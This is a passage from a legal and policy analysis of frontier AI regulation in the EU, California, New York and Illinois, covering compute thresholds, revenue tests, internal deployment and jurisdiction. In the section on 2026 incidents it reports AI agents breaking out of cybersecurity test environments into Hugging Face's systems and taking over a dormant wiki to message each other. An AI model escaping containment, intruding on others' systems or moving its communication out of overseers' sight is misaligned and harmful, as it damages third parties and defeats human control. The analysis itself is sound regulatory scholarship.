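New York's smaller frontier developers may have little reason to fear enforcement by the attorney general. The civil penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never publishes its basic report breaks the law but isn't liable under that clause. Illinois copied the size of New York's penalties, according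 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Calculating a model's training compute

For many large language models, the Commission's guidelines use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The table applies the formula to three imaginary models.

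| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU systemic-risk tier | State frontier category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Outside | Outside |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Inside | Outside |
| 10¹² | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Inside | Inside |

The smallest model still counts as a general-purpose model under EU law, so its developer has documentation and copyright duties. The developer of the middle model must also notify the European Commission and manage systemic risks, but has no duties under California's frontier law.

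If the company that built the largest model had $300 million in revenue last year, California would require it only to publish the basic report and report serious incidents. It would not need a safety framework or have to tell the state about risks from its own staff's use of the model. With $600 million in revenue, it would have to meet all four requirements for the same model.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia H100 chips, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes they achieve half of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days and 10²⁶ in about 234 days. Someone with access to a data centre's records could therefore check a developer's figure without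 examining the model.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold, when the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### What goes into the count

The formula describes one training run, but developers now do much more. After that run, they fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked. The laws treat these later steps differently.

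| Computing used for | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by another company | That company takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute | No separate rule |
| Writing private synthetic training data | Counts, including data the developer discards | Not mentioned |
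| Training the larger model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' questions | Does not count as training | Not mentioned |

#### Changes by another company

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the middle model in the table above, the limit is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company could use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning without taking on any of these duties. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below the limit.

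If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the limit for a model in the systemic-risk tier becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed that limit and become a provider.

The one-third rule can also leave a model above the threshold with nobody responsible for its systemic risks. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The modified model's training compute totals 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still hold the second company responsible if the change was significant.

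The state laws have no such fraction. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that a developer "has used, or intends to use". A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model is therefore probably not a frontier developer, although the statute could be clearer about whether the original training counts towards the start-up's total.

#### Synthetic data and distillation

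Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models generate. The Commission counts the computing used to produce this data unless the data is public. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on only the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Failed experiments do not count if the developer throws the data away and learns only general lessons from them.

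Distillation is harder to deal with because a small "student" model can gain abilities from a larger "teacher". Suppose the largest model in the table is the teacher and the smallest is the student. Training the student takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher generates all 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens of the student's training data, that takes about another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. On the wording of the guidelines, the total of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put the student in the EU's stricter tier if the data was private.

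If the teacher generates only a tenth of the data, the total falls to 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the student is outside the tier. The guidelines exclude the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher. In California, the student is probably outside the category in both cases, because the statute mentions only training runs, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

New York's legislators saw this problem. An earlier text from the New York State Senate treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version Hochul first signed covered distilled models if their computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to JD Supra. The amended definition does not mention distillation.

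#### Time spent on answers

A model can often solve harder problems by working on them for longer, but none of the laws count this computing towards training, so it doesn't change the model's legal category. Suppose the smallest model in the table generates 100,000 tokens of working for each difficult question. Each answer takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a billion answers take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the computing used to train the model. In the EU, this computing would count only if the developer kept the answers private and trained another model on them.

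### Misspecified legal proxies

A legal proxy such as compute always misclassifies some cases. It is misspecified if the errors are predictable, so that the law regularly misses a certain kind of dangerous case or catches a certain kind of harmless one. Better measurement does not fix this, because an inspector could count the distilled student model's operations perfectly and still put it outside the category, even if it were as good as its teacher at finding software flaws.

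OSHA's retail exemption for West Fertilizer had the same fault. It depended on the source of the store's income, which had no bearing on whether its ammonia could leak, so more careful bookkeeping would only have confirmed the exemption.

Compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for the harm the model could do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that layered proxies like this are especially likely to drift away from their purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. To stay under the threshold, developers could distil models or let them work longer on answers.

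Developers already have good commercial reasons to do both, because small models are cheaper to run. A proxy can therefore fail even if no one tries to evade it, and a regulator who looked only for deliberate avoidance would miss the change.

Compute is also a poor basis for classifying specialised models. Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained primarily on biological sequence data. A model trained mainly on genomes, using 5 × 10²³ operations, would have exceeded the lower threshold. The state categories exclude it because its compute is far below 10²⁶, and its training data may also be too narrow. If it can perform only a narrow range of tasks, it falls outside the EU AI Act's general-purpose category too, under the same requirement that excludes harmless weather models.

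### Whether compute still tracks capability

Critics of compute thresholds point out that training methods keep improving. Suppose, using an invented rate, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2028. A developer could then train an equally capable model in 2028 and stay below both the state and EU thresholds.

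Companies keep building larger models, so ordinary ones cross thresholds that once marked the frontier. In an early count, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. The first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Extrapolating the trend gave about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

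A fixed threshold can therefore be too low for some models and too high for others. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt the middle model in the table from the stricter duties, which might be reasonable if much better models were on sale. But it would still miss small models with dangerous abilities, and would exclude more of them than the current threshold does.

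SB 53 omits two tests that California's legislators had tried, one after the other, in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill at first covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance test would have caught efficient models. A later version replaced it with a cost test, so a model had to exceed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. This protected developers of models that had become cheap to train, but the bill no longer covered capable models below the compute threshold.

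#### Measuring before training

The main argument for using compute to define frontier models is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. A developer cannot test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and even then people can disagree about which tests to use and what score is dangerous. Under a capability definition, a developer might not know whether it needed to prepare for regulation until the model was finished. Compute is also harder to manipulate than the other technical inputs and more closely correlated with performance, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

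This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must notify a regulator and test their models, but a weak one for leaving everyone else alone, because a threshold can be easy for officials to apply even if some models below it are unsafe. The European Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and describes the approach as the most suitable one for now.

#### Sparing small firms

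A high compute threshold also keeps most start-ups and university laboratories out of the frontier categories. In 2024, training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations cost over $100 million, so nobody would have crossed the threshold by accident. Most businesses that use AI never train a large model and can ignore these laws.

This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the same run cost $10 million in a few years, a modest-sized company could become a frontier developer even if its model were far behind the best. California would then require only the basic report and incident reports, which are not very burdensome. The EU's stricter duties would affect the company more because they apply regardless of revenue.

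#### Designation and review

Unlike the states, the EU can place efficient models in its systemic-risk tier even if they fall below the compute threshold. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others. It could, for example, designate a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that matched the best on the market. The developer's extra duties would start when it learned of the decision, perhaps months after the model went on sale.

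A general-purpose model legally belongs in the stricter tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, regardless of its compute. But the Commission's guidelines explain that, under the current rules, developers must notify the Commission only when a model crosses the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model already in the tier. The developer of an efficient model could therefore be subject to all the stricter duties without having to tell anyone that it had built the model, and the Commission would have to notice the model on its own.

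Better criteria for capability would make such models easier to identify. In February 2026, however, an internal Commission note placed work on systemic-risk criteria among its lower priorities and a review of the compute threshold among its higher ones, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission had not committed to an update by April, when Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

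The EU's rebuttal procedure deals better with models that have fallen behind. The stricter tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. The developer of a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could submit test scores showing that the model was well behind the best and ask for it to be removed from the tier. That takes work for each model, but nobody has to change the threshold.

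In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify that the company is covered. But it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. Legislatures can act quickly, as New York's did when it rewrote its definitions within about three months of the governor's first signature, although the new definitions were narrower.

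### What the revenue threshold measures

Revenue is a rough measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but not much of a measure of danger, since a model does not become safer when its developer's revenue falls. New York's legislature originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the legislature used spending because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. The amendments replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

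The revenue test is practical to apply because companies already keep accounts and officials can read them without technical knowledge. Because the test includes affiliates, a large corporation cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with few sales. Nor does the test exempt the best-known developers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have revenue far above $500 million.

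The test works badly when a newcomer is well funded. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has almost no customers. Its investors' revenue does not count unless they control the company or share a common owner with it. The start-up therefore gets the lighter duties, although it could easily pay a few people to write a safety framework. At 2024 prices, training a model above the compute threshold cost more than $100 million, so the exemption protects few firms that are short of money.

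The test also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer with $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would keep the lighter duties until January 2028, and could release several frontier models in 2027 without publishing a risk assessment.

California's legislators deliberately excluded the lighter tier from some of SB 53's requirements, although they knew that size was an imperfect guide to risk. The law states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. If a company in the lighter tier had a model that could cause a catastrophe, the current law would not require it to publish the assessment that would reveal the danger.

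## Models in testing or used only inside the company

A model can exceed every computing threshold while its developer keeps it off the market. Many of the duties on frontier models would then not apply, because lawmakers based their timing on product law, which mostly applies once a product is sold. This matters to the third premise, that the new frontier categories miss much of what is important, because a model can do useful and dangerous work without being released.

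### Why product law starts at sale

Product safety law applies to a kettle when it is sold. Faulty prototypes endanger only the manufacturer's own staff, whom workplace safety law already protects. Sale is also a convenient time for officials to check the kettle, because the design is final and an inspector can buy one in a shop and test it. The EU's AI Act follows this pattern. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in law and technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who calls the Act "product legislation".

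AI companies use unreleased models to help build later ones. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. Kwon and Casper write that staff, unlike customers, may use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. When used internally, the model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A sabotaged or badly instructed model with that access could damage later models that millions of people use.

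Internal use can begin long before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model. Training, testing and use overlapped, so nothing before release resembled a finished product going on sale.

Some models never go on sale. Kwon and Casper argue that developers have a strong incentive to keep their most capable systems for themselves, because a system that automates research can give a company a lead over its competitors.

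### What the AI Act covers

The Act treats models and AI systems differently. A model is the trained network. A company builds a system that people can use, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, by adding an interface, tools and instructions to a model. The duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents apply to models.

Under Article 2(1), the Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and companies that place systems on that market or put them into service. Placing on the market means supplying a model or system in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. If a developer's own engineers are the only people who use a model, it is unclear whether the developer has supplied it to any market.

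"Putting into service" is broader, because Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives its engineers in Dublin a new coding agent has therefore probably put a system into service, even if no customer sees it. That alone would change little, because most of the Act's duties for systems concern high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants, and coding is probably not one. It matters more whether the Act also covers the model inside the agent.

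#### Recital 97

The best argument that the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company comes from Recital 97. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret unclear articles but do not let them override clear ones. Under this recital, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper, who draw on Pistillo's work, conclude that most models in operational use inside a company would come under the Act this way. Staff need tools and connections to use a model for real work, and adding those turns it into a system.

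Under an exception in the same recital, the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A tool that books meeting rooms would qualify, but an agent that writes the code for a chatbot the company sells might not. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A court could take "always" to mean that the exception never covers these models.

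#### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. An example would be a model that researchers train to deceive people in order to study how to detect deception. Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption should not extend to a system that speeds up commercial model development, because the purpose of that research is to create a product.

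Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. On a broad reading, this exemption ends when employees start to rely on a system for their work, since the company has then put it into service for its own use. On a narrow reading, a model stays exempt until release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports the narrow reading, because it excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

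The table applies both readings to an unreleased model above the EU's compute threshold.

| What the developer does with the model | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tests whether it can break into simulated computers | Exempt as testing | Exempt |
| Builds a deceptive version solely to study deception | Exempt as scientific research | Exempt |
| Lets engineers use it to write code for a product on sale | Covered | Not covered |
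| Lets it design and run experiments for the next commercial model | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Sells access to it in the EU | Covered | Covered |

#### Which reading is stronger

Pistillo calls the matter an open question. The wording of Article 2(1) favours the narrow reading, because its drafters used both triggers in the same sentence but applied only placing on the market to models. The broad reading fits developers' duties better. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out, and they can do little about those risks if the duty begins only after development has finished.

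The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This works well for a model that the developer eventually sells. If training starts in January, staff use the model from June and it goes on sale in December, the Commission could then ask whether the developer had managed the risks all year. But if the developer cancels the release in November, it is unclear whether any duties ever applied, even though the model was just as dangerous until then.

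Lawmakers had good reasons to exempt research. A laboratory may train hundreds of experimental models that never do anything important, and it has to let a model try hacking to find out how well it can do it. If every test required paperwork, developers might run fewer tests. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate experiments. These reasons are much weaker once a model does a company's everyday work.

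#### Lighter paperwork for internal models

Even on the broad reading, a developer would have to give the Commission less information about an internal model than about one on sale. Many developers show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

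Signatories promise to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. But Kwon and Casper find that signatories must produce a detailed report, with capabilities and test results, only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a high-level description of the company's safety processes. Signatories also set their own levels of acceptable risk. A developer could decide that an internal model can have weaker safeguards because only employees use it, even though those employees can give it far more access than a customer could.

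### Internal use under the state laws

California's SB 53 avoids the EU's problem by explicitly covering internal use. Large frontier developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also send confidential summaries of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

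SB 53 does not define "extensively", and Kwon and Casper find the same omission in New York's RAISE Act. A developer with 3,000 employees might have 300 of them use a new model every day in March to draft emails and fix small bugs. In April, ten of its engineers might set 5,000 copies of another model running experiments day and night. The developer can choose whether to count users, which would make the March model the more extensively used, or work done, which would point to the April model. The April model is also likely to be the riskier of the two.

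The missing definition of "extensively" matters less than it might, because the word appears only in the duty to review assessments before a decision. The framework and the regular summaries concern any amount of internal use. However, the summaries cover only assessments the developer has made. A developer that waits to assess a model until it considers the use extensive may have nothing to send before then.

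New York's internal-use duties are nearly identical to California's but do not start until 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires the summaries. All three states require the public reports only at release, so the public may learn nothing about a model that stays inside the company.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, covers internal models but provides few ways to enforce its rules on them. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to give officials code, training data and model weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system if the developer hasn't complied, and "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the ban would not affect a developer that never released its system.

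### Assessments of a model that keeps changing

A company that sells access to a model has a reason to keep each version stable, because customers build software that depends on it, but it has no similar reason to keep an internal model stable. Kwon and Casper describe internal models that a company retrains on its own code, connects to new tools and copies into several versions for different jobs. A risk assessment may therefore describe a version that the company stops using within a couple of months.

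Both the EU's code and the state laws try to address this by requiring updates after important changes. The code expects a new evaluation when, for example, a model gains tools or uses more computing power to answer. The developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. California also leaves companies to judge their own changes, and a company's safety framework must explain how it decides that it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures.

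An invented example shows how small changes can add up. In January a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and its developer decides that a rise of five percentage points would be a material change. Engineers then update the model every week, adding two points each time. After ten weeks the model completes 40% of the tasks, but no single update has reached the limit. If the developer had compared each version with the one it assessed in January, the third update would have exceeded the limit.

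California's regular summaries reduce this problem because they are due even if the company judges that nothing is material. On a three-month schedule, the state would hear about the model in the example within weeks of the tenth update. But the company doesn't have to include the underlying test results in a summary, so it might not mention that the score had doubled.

### The 2026 incidents

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI said an internal research model that it never released was mainly responsible for that breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. On the narrow reading of the AI Act, OpenAI had no systemic-risk duties for that model.

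The Indian Express reported that both companies briefed the Commission before they went public. Days later, on 2 August, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Office can fine developers, restrict their models and order them to correct problems. It can also compel them to answer questions, as Agence Europe explains, and ask them to withdraw or recall a model on the EU market.

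#### Which incidents developers had to report

OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* said in September that the company had not formally reported a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

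In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to message each other. News reports conflict on whether the company reported the incident to the EU. Euractiv wrote that it had not, while The Next Web wrote that a Commission spokesman had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when.

The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. The code of practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that a model can misbehave without causing measurable harm, as happened on the wiki, and that no deadline clearly applies in such cases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes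 that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those on the wiki. His view fits SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, since there is no sign that the agents on the wiki injured anyone.

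### The Commission's inquiry

By September the Commission had sent its first formal questions to AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. On 9 October the Commission also held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

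Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

#### The argument that an escape triggers the Act

A Commission official who asked not to be named told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the breach affected some of the platform's customers in the EU.

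Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, took a similar position on the record. He told the news agency AFP that the Act can apply to any developer from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for instance through a cyberattack. His statement appears in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He considers it a stretch to claim that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Four members of the European Parliament also believe that the Act does not cover research or tests, and want to close what they call legislative gaps. One of them, Brando Benifei,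 was the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act.

Scannell's reading fits the text better. Article 2 does not list an effect on the market among its triggers. The closest trigger concerns foreign companies whose AI systems produce output for use in the EU, but a company is not using a system's output in any ordinary sense when that system breaks into the company's servers. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary test outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data, which describes a planned trial much better than an accident.

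The Commission has an easier route if a released model was involved, because it would not need to settle whether the Act covers models that never leave the company. Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent in the Hugging Face breach. If either was already on sale in the EU, or went on sale there later, the Commission could examine how OpenAI had managed that model's risks throughout its life.

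#### The comparison with a laboratory virus

The Commission likens the Hugging Face breach to a virus escaping from a laboratory, but the comparison also shows how limited its stated position is. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses must meet containment rules before anything escapes, and inspectors can check the airlocks when nothing has gone wrong. If the AI Act applies only once a model has escaped and affected the market, a developer with a badly secured test environment has no duties under the Act until that happens.

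Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes a more ambitious theory. People familiar with the inquiry suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then judge the precautions a company took before the escape. This would make the Act more useful, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce during testing.

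Gori raises a related problem with the EU's Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for defective products. A manufacturer can argue in its defence that a product left the company's control against the company's will. He asks whether this defence should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. A developer that gave an agent an open internet connection and one whose agent overcame several layers of security could both say they never meant to let it out.

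#### Possible investigations and fines

Each company received two requests for information, and the Commission had their answers by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing the answers. It had not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

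The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses to take corrective measures or supplies incomplete information. That power may be easier to use in this inquiry, because a misleading answer to an official question would itself be an offence.

OpenAI could also argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began. The Hugging Face breach happened before that date, although the developers' duties had applied since August 2025. The Commission might reply that any failure to manage the risks continued after that date.

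Fines may also matter more here than the AI Office's other powers. A recall makes a company take a dangerous product away from customers, but an unreleased model has no customers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also respond to an order by saying it has shut the model down and switched to another. He thinks regulators should focus on preventing the next incident, for example by restricting models' internet access until the company has fixed the problem. On the narrow reading of the Act, the AI Office could not impose such a restriction on a model the developer never intended to sell.

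The office would also need people who can judge whether a test environment is secure. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect. American developers' models can be hard for the EU to examine even when the developers cooperate. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, but AFP reports that the agency could test it only after months of negotiations because the US government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad.

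Ordinary law avoids some of these difficulties. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The court will have to consider whether the company is responsible for what its agents did, but not whether anyone had placed them on the market.

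## Which country's or state's rules apply

The European Commission can question OpenAI and Anthropic about their models because both companies, though based in San Francisco, also do business in Europe. But a developer can meet a law's definition of a regulated company, including under the new frontier categories, and still have no obligations because it trains and sells its models elsewhere.

### The border between legal systems

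Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, described two porous borders in financial regulation: the regulatory perimeter, which separates regulated firms from those with less regulation or none, and the border between states with different laws. Allen and Lastra (2018), in *Border Problems II*, treat the second as an outgrowth of the first, because a firm regulated in its home country is unregulated from a neighboring country's point of view. They point out that cryptocurrency businesses often gather in permissive countries and serve customers in stricter ones.

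A firm can move to another country without changing what it is or does, as it would have to do to leave the regulatory perimeter at home. A move abroad is also harder to remedy. When lending moved to Britain's fringe banks, Parliament could extend bank regulation to them, but it would have had much less power over a bank in Zurich with no British office. To regulate a foreign firm, a legislature needs a territorial hook, which is some connection to its own territory, such as a customer or a server. It also needs a way to enforce the law, and a fine has little effect on a company with no local assets or sales to lose.

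### Each law's territorial hook

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before doing so, so that officials have someone to contact. Where the model was trained does not matter, so a laboratory that trained a model in Paris and sold it only in Brazil would probably have no duties under the Act's rules for models.

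New York's test is broader in one respect. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Any one of these is enough, and a model can be developed or operating there without being released. If 20 engineers in Manhattan help train a model that never goes on sale, the Act probably covers it, even if the rest of the work happens in Texas.

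From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not do any of these things in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, which is a form of registration. The statement lists the company's offices in the state, its main owners and three people officials can contact.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that California's SB 53 has no such clause. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what the company has trained, so as written it could apply to a company in Paris with no Californian customers. A court would probably not apply it to that company, because California's courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to.

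The US Constitution also limits how far a state may burden trade with other states, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. MultiState suggests that the clause in New York's RAISE Act could help the law survive a challenge on this ground. But the doctrine looks weaker than it once did, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. A Texas developer with Californian customers would therefore struggle to argue that SB 53 is invalid merely because it affects work done in Texas. The issue has mattered little in practice so far because several leading developers are headquartered in California.

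### One model in three countries

Suppose a company in Seattle trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a Texas data centre. It runs the model on servers in Japan and sells access only to customers in Germany. It has revenue of $600 million, but no staff, servers or customers in California, New York or Illinois, so no state frontier law is likely to apply.

| Step | Authority | What it may demand |
|---|---|---|
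| Training in the United States | FTC and Commerce Department | The FTC can demand documents and testimony. Commerce may try to require a licence for foreign access. |
| Hosting in Japan | Japanese ministries | No binding duty specific to general-purpose models. Testing requirements apply if the company sells to the government. |
| Use in Germany | The EU's AI Office | Notification, risk assessment and incident reports. The office can also evaluate the model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the company. |

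The Seattle company's German customers do the most to bring it under regular oversight. Because of them, it must assess its model's systemic risks, and the Commission thinks this duty starts with the main training run in Texas. The Commission could take the model off the EU market, but it could not stop the company from using it in Texas. American restrictions can have a wider effect. When Commerce restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off for everyone, including its European customers.

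Japan has little say in this example, but the United States can influence what happens on foreign servers by controlling the chips inside them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 about a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Such a rule affects who gets computing power but does not govern how carefully they use it.

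A small change to the example can change which rules apply. If the company moved its servers from Japan to Buffalo, the model would be operating in New York, so the company would have to publish a safety framework even though all its customers were German. If it moved the servers to Frankfurt and sold only to Brazilians, the servers alone would probably not bring the model under the AI Act. In that case no government would regularly receive a risk assessment, although the FTC could still ask for one.

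### Rules in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

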